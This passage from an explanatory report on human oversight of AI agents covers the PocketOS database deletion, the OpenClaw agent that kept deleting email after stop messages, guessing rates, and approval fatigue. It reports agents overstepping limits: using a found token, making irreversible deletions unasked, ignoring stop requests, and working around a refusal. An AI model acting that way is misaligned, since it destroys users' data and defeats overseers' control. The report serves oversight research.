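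OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. In Crane's earlier account, 30 hours was how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. When he wrote it, PocketOS was already running again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in its records.

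The recovery was better than Crane had feared. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back and explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's message confirming the recovery and describes it as apparently complete. However, Saturday's customers had arrived by the time the data came back.

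Crane and Railway partly disagree about the cause. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could delete a database. He complains that all of Railway's tokens carry full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, some limited to a single project, but admits that the set-up process made the broad ones easiest to choose. A token restricted to the test environment might have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent tried to do.

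When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An explanation generated afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the command, but Railway's account is similar. If that account is right, the error resembles a human mistake rather than a slip. Whether AI systems express useful doubt before such errors is a separate question.

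The search for a token in an unrelated file was unusual and a possible warning sign before the deletion. Somebody reading every step as it happened might have objected, but people rarely watch routine work that closely, and Crane does not report how long the search lasted. Railway could have seen a more general risk earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume, a unit of stored data, deleted on 13 April. An employee answers that deletions through this interface are immediate and permanent, while those made through Railway's website can be undone for 48 hours. Railway could have changed the interface in response, but Crane could not have learned from the thread that an error was coming on a particular Friday afternoon.

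In this case the problem was the short lead time. Even a fully attentive supervisor with a perfect stop button would have been too late unless someone had already been reading along.

### Summer Yue's inbox and the stop messages

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, could see and understand what her agent was doing but had trouble stopping it. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through a messaging app, to her email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she approved. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her posts on his blog and described her screenshot of the conversation.

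At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on. By then it was running commands to clear out old mail, including one labelled a "nuclear option". At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop. The agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini computer that hosted it and ended the process.

The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost, but this summary is also AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

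Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which an agent's software shortens the record of a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. Her large inbox triggered this step, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. The agent had produced good results for weeks, but the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that these came from a test inbox, which Yue said had won her trust. The test inbox was small, so it gave no warning of what would happen with a large one.

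Compaction may still have been a usable precursor, because it happened at a definite moment before the deletions and made an error more likely. Yue probably had no reason to look for it, but the software could have detected it and repeated her instruction or paused. She did see the commands, and her messages show that she had understood enough to object by 6:01.

Yue's attempt to intervene failed because her messages did not work as stop commands. According to *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to OpenClaw's code, the software already stopped a run if the user typed "/stop" or a single word such as "stop", "abort" or "wait". Yue typed phrases and sentences, which the software apparently passed on as ordinary conversation. A one-word message might have worked, though few people would think to shorten their message in an emergency.

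OpenClaw (2026) added new stop phrases in a release whose version number is dated 24 February, the day after Willison's post. They include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", which match two of her messages so closely that the incident probably prompted the change. But the software still requires the whole message to match a stop phrase. At 6:02 she told the agent to stop but added a few more words, so that message might still not stop it.

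### No time, no understanding or no way to stop

More time would have helped in each case only under certain conditions.

| Case | Main obstacle | Effect of extra time alone | What would have removed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No time between the command and the deletion | Useful if somebody was watching or received an alert | A step that held the command back |
| Knight Capital | Staff did not understand the fault | Little, while they kept searching and the orders continued | A rule for disconnecting without a diagnosis |
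| Yue's inbox | The messages did not stop the agent | Only enough to reach the computer | A stop control that worked from the phone |

The obstacles can also occur together. Railway has since delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but a delay helps only if someone notices the pending deletion and knows that it is wrong. Even with a reliable stop button, Knight's staff would still have needed to know when to press it, and pressing it might have interrupted legitimate trading for their customers. They had to weigh that risk while they were still unsure what was happening.

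*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that poor arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Yue, for example, knew more about AI safety than almost any other user and had asked for a veto over every deletion, but the veto existed only as a sentence in a conversation that the software could shorten.

### Whether AI agents leave less time

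The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that the greater autonomy of AI agents makes it harder for people to intervene before failures cause harm. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot has a chance to notice the problem before acting on it, whereas an agent can carry out the bad idea itself.

PocketOS fits this warning well, but fast automated harm predates today's agents. Knight's losses in 2012 came from conventional software.

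An engineer who typed the same deletion command as PocketOS's agent would have lost the same data just as quickly. Unlike Knight's order system, though, agents choose their own steps. Knight's programmers could in principle have listed everything their system could do, but nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete anything or expected it to look for a token.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testers cannot list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that checking only the finished output misses errors. It concludes that people need to assess the agent's actions while it is working. That is sensible, but it means the supervisor again needs enough time to intervene.

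One objection is that agents often work for a long time, which should give people plenty of time to step in. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These figures are how long the tasks would take a person, and an agent may be faster, but many runs last hours.

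The objection holds when errors take effect only at the end. Suppose an agent spends three hours writing a program based on a false assumption, and a colleague reviews the program before anyone uses it. The lead time then includes the rest of the run and the review, so a person who steps away for a while can still prevent the harm.

When a single step takes effect at once, the time to intervene runs only from the first detectable sign to that step's effect, however long the whole run is. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps in four hours, or one every 29 seconds on average. A supervisor who spent 20 seconds judging each step would be busy for nearly three of the four hours. A nine-second deletion would take up less than 0.1% of the run, and the supervisor would have to catch it before it started.

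Long runs also make it harder to keep watching. In the moving-dot experiment, students missed most of the rare targets in the final block, even though they watched for less time than many agents work. Most people who start an agent on a long job will reasonably do something else. A driver using a phone needs an extra second or so to take over, but someone who has left the room may need several minutes to find out there is a problem.

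Running several agents at once leaves even less time. With ten agents working at the pace in the example, a new step would begin every 2.9 seconds, about as long as an average driver needs to start braking. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes effective oversight as difficult at such speed and scale, especially when agents interact or start new agents. It adds that emergency stop switches and rollbacks to an earlier state may not work for irreversible actions.

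The warning by Bengio and colleagues therefore applies much more to some individual steps than to whole tasks. Most of an agent's work may leave plenty of time to correct errors, but a supervisor needs to know in advance which few steps do not.

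## Whether AI systems give warning signs of their own

A supervisor who can't watch every step an agent takes needs some sign of which steps to check. A model can answer "I don't know", an agent can pause to request input, and software can look for signs of uncertainty in the numbers a model computes before it writes anything. But these signs are very uneven. On one test of factual knowledge, a leading model gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it failed to answer correctly, while another did so in only 4%.

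### Looking for hesitation in a language model

In Pinet and Nozari's experiment, people took longer to start typing a word they went on to get wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, don't pause in this way, because they do roughly the same amount of computation for every token (a word or part of a word) they write, right or wrong. When their text appears slowly, the cause is more likely to be a busy server.

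Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and long or wavering reasoning can be a sign that a problem is hard. This sign may become less useful, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute. Developers can also look for uncertainty in token probabilities, in disagreement among repeated answers, and in the model's internal activity.

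At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

**probability of an answer = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

A low probability could trigger a warning. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, and they are available before anyone sees the answer. But they mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. An answer of five tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.59, even if the only doubt was between two ways of stating the same fact. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length but can hide a real doubt. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each and the one that states the year has 0.3, the geometric average is still 0.93.

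Warning signs are harder to find in an AI agent's commands. A deletion command is mostly fixed syntax, so nearly every token is predictable once the agent starts writing it. If PocketOS's agent did guess that its deletion would affect only the test environment, that doubtful assumption may not have appeared in the command.

Comparing repeated answers gets around the wording problem. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A developer can ask it ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how spread out they are:

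**disagreement = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If six answers give 1985 as the year of an accident, three give 1986 and one gives 1984, the disagreement is about 1.3. If all ten agree, it is 0. An agent's software could use the same method by having the model propose its next command several times and holding the command back if the proposals differ. This multiplies the computation required, and it works poorly when the model is consistently wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all five of five attempts will agree on it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the check will miss the error.

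The third method resembles the brain recordings described earlier. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model answers questions with known answers, then train a simple program, called a probe, to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common type of probe adds up the activations, each multiplied by a weight it has learned, and converts the total, S, into a probability:

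**estimated chance of an error = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))**

Leakage between training and test data inflated the original MEG forecasts, and it can inflate a probe's results too if near-copies of a question appear in both sets. A probe may also learn only that models tend to get questions on obscure subjects wrong, which is little help in judging a particular answer. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which normally only the developer of a closed model has.

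All three methods could fail on an error that the model treats as well established. If its training data repeated a falsehood often enough, the model may give it a high probability and repeat it every time. The model would then be much like the person with strong evidence for the wrong answer, who responds quickly and without doubt. A probe could still catch the error, but only if the model's activations differ when it repeats a falsehood. When errors are rare, even a good probe would raise mostly false alarms.

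### How often models guess

Users of a chatbot normally see none of these numbers. The warning they can see is the model saying that it does not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this warning is missing, using hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It calls the result a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

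**wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)**

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those on which it held back. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

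These figures are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy or its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). For three of the models, this is enough to estimate the results of asking 100 of these questions.

| Result per 100 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
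|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Partial or not attempted | 17 | 37 | 50 |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 79% | 93% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most questions right, but users had more reason to check a full answer from it than one from either Gemini model.

A model's refusal to answer works as a warning of its own errors. If partial answers also count as warnings, which is generous, the sensitivity of this warning is 100% minus the guessing rate, or 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 96% for Gemini 4 Argon. The guessing rate ignores false alarms, meaning questions a model declined but would have answered correctly, so a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Some of Argon's unanswered questions may be false alarms, although it may also just know less than Carbon.

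The figure also depends heavily on how a tester measures it. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% after a correction. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%. The gap is so wide that the two almost certainly measured different things. Artificial Analysis's rate covers only questions that the model did not get right, on a test from which it has removed questions that had become too easy. Someone asking everyday questions would get far fewer wrong answers than 50% suggests.

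A model can phrase an invented date as fluently as a correct one, with no slow keystroke to signal the error. A user therefore sees much the same confident answer whether the model guesses 59% of the time or 4%.

One likely reason for the guessing is the way developers and testers have scored models. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models to attempt everything. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, which beats the zero for declining. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

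**p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1**

which is positive only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. Medicine or aviation would call for a much larger penalty.

### How often agents stop to ask

An AI agent that stops to ask a question gives a better warning than most signs that precede human error, because it waits for the answer. The person can take as long as they need, whereas a drowsy driver's car keeps moving while the alarm sounds. The difficulty is that the agent may not ask at the right moments.

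Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. It divided sessions into turns, which lasted from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, when their length peaked.

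Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic's sensible explanation is that people who approve every action can reject a bad one beforehand and have little need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when something goes wrong.

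Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that its questions are related to difficulty, although an agent that asked at random moments during hard tasks would show the same pattern. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

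| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
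| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

Claude did the sorting, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check it, so the percentages are approximate.

The missing credentials are relevant to the PocketOS case, in which an agent running on a Claude model in a different product used a token it found when it could have asked for access. Anthropic's figures count only the stops that happened, so they don't show how often an agent carried on when it should have stopped. We therefore know roughly how often agents stop, but not the sensitivity of this warning sign, meaning how often they stop when they should.

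The figures may also be going out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace users' approval of each action by default on several of its plans. People who no longer approve each action may interrupt more often or stop watching.

### Predicting when a person will step in

Another approach is to train an agent to ask at the moments when its user would have interrupted. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected a data set for this purpose, CowCorpus, in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, with a web-browsing agent that they could pause or override. The 400 sessions contain more than 4,200 actions, about two-thirds by the agent and the rest by people.

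People stepped in to correct errors, to enforce preferences they had not mentioned at the start, and to help with awkward parts of websites such as drop-down menus. Some rarely intervened, some took over late and finished the task themselves, and others made brief corrections and handed control back.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. The models' input was the current web page, the session so far and the agent's proposed action. The researchers left out people who never intervened, and tested the models on 251 steps. Users intervened at 37 of these. The researchers report accuracy and a score that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, from which we can estimate how many alarms each model raised.

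| Model | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 34 | 188 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 21% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 18% |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The main result is that training raised accuracy in predicting interventions by 61.4–63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. The untrained model had flagged almost every step, so most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. A program that never predicted an intervention would also have scored 85.3%, because people left the agent alone on that share of steps.

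Training raised the share of correct alarms to half, but the trained model still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. If people stepped in once per 1,000 steps instead of about once in seven, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. The commercial models in the comparison are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which might do better without special training.

In a further test, 16 people used an agent that asked for help only when a trained model predicted they would want to step in. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated an agent without the predictions. Only four of the 16 had tried both versions, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap in ratings. The ratings covered effort, control and perceived speed, not whether the agent made fewer errors.

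CowCorpus also records what users did rather than what would have been best. If a user missed an error, that step counts as one where the agent could safely continue. A model trained on such data could learn to overlook the same errors as those users.

### Agreement on when to intervene

Trained people may not agree on the right moments to intervene. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the record of a coding agent fixing a bug in an astronomy program. The agent took 56 actions, struggled in the middle and eventually succeeded. The annotators worked separately, using the same written instructions, and marked each action where they thought the agent should have paused, reconsidered its approach or explained what was unclear.

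They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and only six were on two. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much people disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

**α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 0.2738 / 0.2874 ≈ 0.047**

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One pair of annotators agreed moderately, while another pair agreed less than chance would predict. One annotator had first flagged 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

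This is only one run of one agent, so the exact value means little. The lack of a unanimous choice is also unremarkable with lists this short, because random flagging would have produced only about 0.2 unanimous choices on average. A run that ends well may also be harder to judge than one that ends in a deleted database. Still, an alarm trained on one annotator's choices would reflect that person's opinion.

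Annotators agreed more in studies that asked a narrower question. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and judged whether an agent should act, ask, make a request or refuse. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.437 for the four options and 0.543 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), annotators judged whether an agent's actions on a computer fitted its task, and their agreement was 0.84 on a similar scale.

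Hindsight may help too. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), pairs of annotators labelled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents with details such as where the trouble began and what caused it. Their agreement was between 0.78 and 0.94, but both members of a pair started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar.

People therefore seem to agree much more on whether an action was off-task, or where a failed run went wrong, than on when to interrupt a run in progress. This is partly because the decision to interrupt also depends on how disruptive an interruption would be and how likely the agent is to recover by itself. Two supervisors can see the same problem and reasonably disagree about whether to give the agent three more attempts.

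Modgil also tested automatic triggers. One modelled the agent's "frustration" as if the agent were a human developer, and raised an alarm when the frustration passed a threshold. Across five runs, it raised alarms on 39–83% of actions, because the modelled frustration rose and never fell. Modgil first took this as evidence that agents, unlike people, do not recover from setbacks. According to a later correction, the software had no way to register recovery, so it would have given this result whether or not the agents recovered.

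Language models were not a reliable substitute for the annotators either. The smallest model tested never called for an intervention. A larger one flagged 6 actions for reconsideration on one attempt and 13 on another, with the same instructions and record.

### People and models compared

Researchers can observe a model far more completely than they can observe a person. A developer can save every number a model computes, while MEG picks up only faint traces of brain activity. A developer can also return a model to the step before an error, which O'Connell's team could not do with people who missed a target. The developer can then run the model from that step a hundred times and change one line of its instructions to see whether the error disappears.

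This advantage is greatest in testing or after something has gone wrong. Rerunning an agent's step safely requires a copy of whatever it acts on, such as a database. A rerun shows how often the error occurs but doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted it. The person supervising an agent usually has much less information than its developer. Crane could read the text his agent had written and the commands it had sent, but he could not inspect the model's activations.

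People are harder to record, but others can read some of their signs without equipment. A first officer can hear doubt in a captain's voice or notice sweating and odd control inputs. People learn to read these signs over a lifetime, and the signs are similar enough across people that a new colleague can use them. But pilots can be slow to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, and a captain who is wrong but calm may show no sign at all.

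Users have had only a few years to learn what an unreliable answer from a language model looks like, and what they learn may not last. Drowsy drivers' eyelids droop in much the same way from year to year, but a model's behavior can change between versions. The guessing rate rose from 4% to 11% between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its successor, Carbon, and from 50% to 59% between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who had learned how far to trust the older model would have to learn again with the newer one.

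## Delays, limits and approvals that make room for intervention

When a system gives no warning before an error, or gives one too late, its designers can still give people time to intervene. They can make the system pause, limit what it can do, make its actions reversible, or require a person's approval before a risky step. Approval is a common safeguard for AI agents, but it depends on people reading what they approve. In one large 2026 experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

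### Automatic pauses

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss in what is now known as the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes a five-second pause just before the recovery.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds, these firms traded more than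 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By then, the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and few buy orders were left.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. A fall of 12.75 points, just over 1%, in about half a second triggered the pause, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), who headed the company that owned the exchange. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to rise.

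The selling program ran for another six minutes while prices were rising, so the pause did not remove the original cause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the recovery to orders that traders entered, changed or cancelled during the pause. Five seconds is too short for most people to make sense of a crash, so software probably produced much of this response. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event can't prove it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

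Other automatic pauses probably made the crash worse. Many trading firms' own systems stopped when prices moved beyond preset limits, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and how much the firm could lose. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Unlike the exchange's pause, which stopped buyers and sellers together, these pauses removed potential buyers while sell orders kept arriving, and some shares sold for a penny.

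American exchanges later adopted price limits for individual shares. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) explains that the exchanges began with a trial of trading pauses and in 2011 filed a plan to replace it with price limits. Suppose a share's reference price is $25 and its limit is 5%. Trades can take place only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, the market has 15 seconds to clear the orders at that price, according to the LULD Plan website. Otherwise, the exchange halts trading in the share for five minutes, which is long enough for a person to check the news.

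A halt also stops people from selling when they have good reason to. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), exchanges propose 20% limits for overnight trading. They acknowledge that the limits could keep prices from reflecting new information, but consider the protection worth it.

### Limits that reject an action outright

A hard limit works without a warning sign because software checks every action against it. The US market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above suitable price or size limits. The controls must also reject orders that would push a customer's or the broker's total exposure past a preset threshold.

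Knight Capital's losses show why the limit on total exposure matters. The losses built up over millions of trades, so a size limit on each order might not have stopped any of those trades. Knight's unwanted positions grew at an average rate that would have reached a total limit of $100 million in about 40 seconds. The rule was already in force, but it had no effect on orders unless the broker had built the control.

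Strict limits also block legitimate large orders, which tempts firms to set them too loosely. Mondaq's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a firm whose limits were "so high that it rendered them ineffective". According to the SEC, the firm disrupted the market at least fifteen times in under two years. FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, warns in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that some firms exempt certain types of order from their checks.

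For AI agents, the equivalent is a narrow set of permissions. An agent can work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it cannot reach other files or systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. But a sandbox needs maintenance because each new capability has to be configured, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. A sandbox also gives little protection if someone leaves a powerful access token inside it.

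Limits based on an action's consequences are easier to understand but harder to enforce. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested software that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete files. In a simulation that banned each category in turn, the software let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed.

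Even a perfectly enforced limit can miss harm that comes from a combination of steps. An agent allowed to read a salary file and edit a public web page could leak the salaries by doing one after the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Agents can also look for a way around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary.

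### Actions that people can undo

A reversible action gives people time to correct an error that nobody predicted. In *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway justifies its new 48-hour delay on deletions by saying that a human hesitates before a bad command, while an agent carries on. But humans don't always catch their mistakes before acting. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who was trying to fix a fault deleted the wrong volume.

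AWS, Amazon's cloud business, imposes a longer wait before it deletes an encryption key, because losing the key makes the data it protects unreadable. The customer must set the wait at 7 to 30 days. The key stops working immediately, so a program that still needs it will usually fail while the customer can still cancel the deletion. The customer can also set an alarm for any attempt to use the key. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a similar safeguard that lets customers recover deleted data for a period they set in advance.

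Backups help only if the same error cannot destroy them too. Abdelwahab explains that the PocketOS command also made the backups appear unavailable in Railway's interface, though the company had other copies at a separate site. Railway now delays deleting backups as well.

A test run can reveal an error before there is anything to undo. Railway's website, for example, can collect proposed changes and show them to the user before any take effect. But a test is less reliable the less it resembles the real task, as Yue found with her small test inbox.

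Keeping deleted data uses storage and can delay other work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complains that a volume awaiting deletion still counts towards a storage limit, and asks for a way to delete it immediately. The request is reasonable, but an agent with the same access could also use that option.

Some actions that seem final can be reversed if the people involved agree on rules for doing so. After the flash crash, exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the worst of the crash. Disclosing a password is different because the recipients can't be made to forget it, so actions like that need a check beforehand.

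### The same command with and without a delay

Suppose an agent mistakenly sends a command to delete a company's live database. Deletion takes 9 seconds once it starts. If there is an alert, it reaches an engineer's phone after 5 seconds. She notices it 2 minutes later, spends 3 minutes checking what the command would delete, and takes 30 seconds to cancel it. The response takes 5 minutes and 35 seconds in total.

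| Design | When people find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | When the database stops working, at about 2:00 | The data is gone before anyone can respond |
| Ten-minute delay, no alert | When the database stops working, at about 2:10 | The company loses the same data ten minutes later |
| Ten-minute delay, with an alert to someone who can cancel | 2:02, when the engineer sees the alert | She cancels the deletion at 2:05:35, with over four minutes to spare |

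Adding an alert to the version without a delay would not help, because it would reach her phone with only four seconds left. The silent delay provides enough time, but nobody knows to use it, so the detection delay uses up the whole lead time.

In early 2023, Google staff setting up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, left one field blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the software therefore assigned a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. A deletion requested by the customer would have triggered a notice, but this one followed a year with no warning. Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work and was helped by backups stored in a separate service.

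The alert can also fail. If the engineer is in a meeting and checks her phone after eight minutes, she will finish about a minute and a half too late. A 48-hour delay would leave her enough time, even if the alert came while she was asleep. Railway's website already combines a 48-hour delay with an email containing a restoration link, as an employee explains in *Postgress volume lost*. The message still has to stand out from routine ones, unlike the emails that Knight's staff overlooked, and the recipient needs the authority to cancel.

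### How carefully people approve

Requiring approval removes the time pressure, but many people still respond almost automatically. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the research company running the study replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command.

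Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

These figures probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were not risking their own projects. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the product can safely run with fewer interruptions. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. Still, the gap is so large that manual approval looks like a poor main defence against this kind of command.

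In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely. But someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by turning prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from the name what the script will do. Some cases involved both.

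*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they have little control over. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a compromise in which software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether that damage is reversible. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and refers the rest to a person.

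Asking only about irreversible steps would make each prompt more informative. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful, one in 100 is irreversible, and every harmful step is irreversible. Limiting prompts to irreversible steps would then raise the share that concern a harmful step from one in 1,000 to one in ten. A reviewer would have much more reason to pay attention, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a shorter series of prompts would help too.

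But showing people fewer prompts is not enough to make them catch unwanted actions. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who were prompted about every action allowed 40% of these seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the prompts that concerned one of the seven.

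Some of that difference may be because the strictest people had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer of these prompts. But that cannot fully explain it, because even counting automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups themselves may also have differed. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people will use the time saved to read the remaining prompts more carefully.

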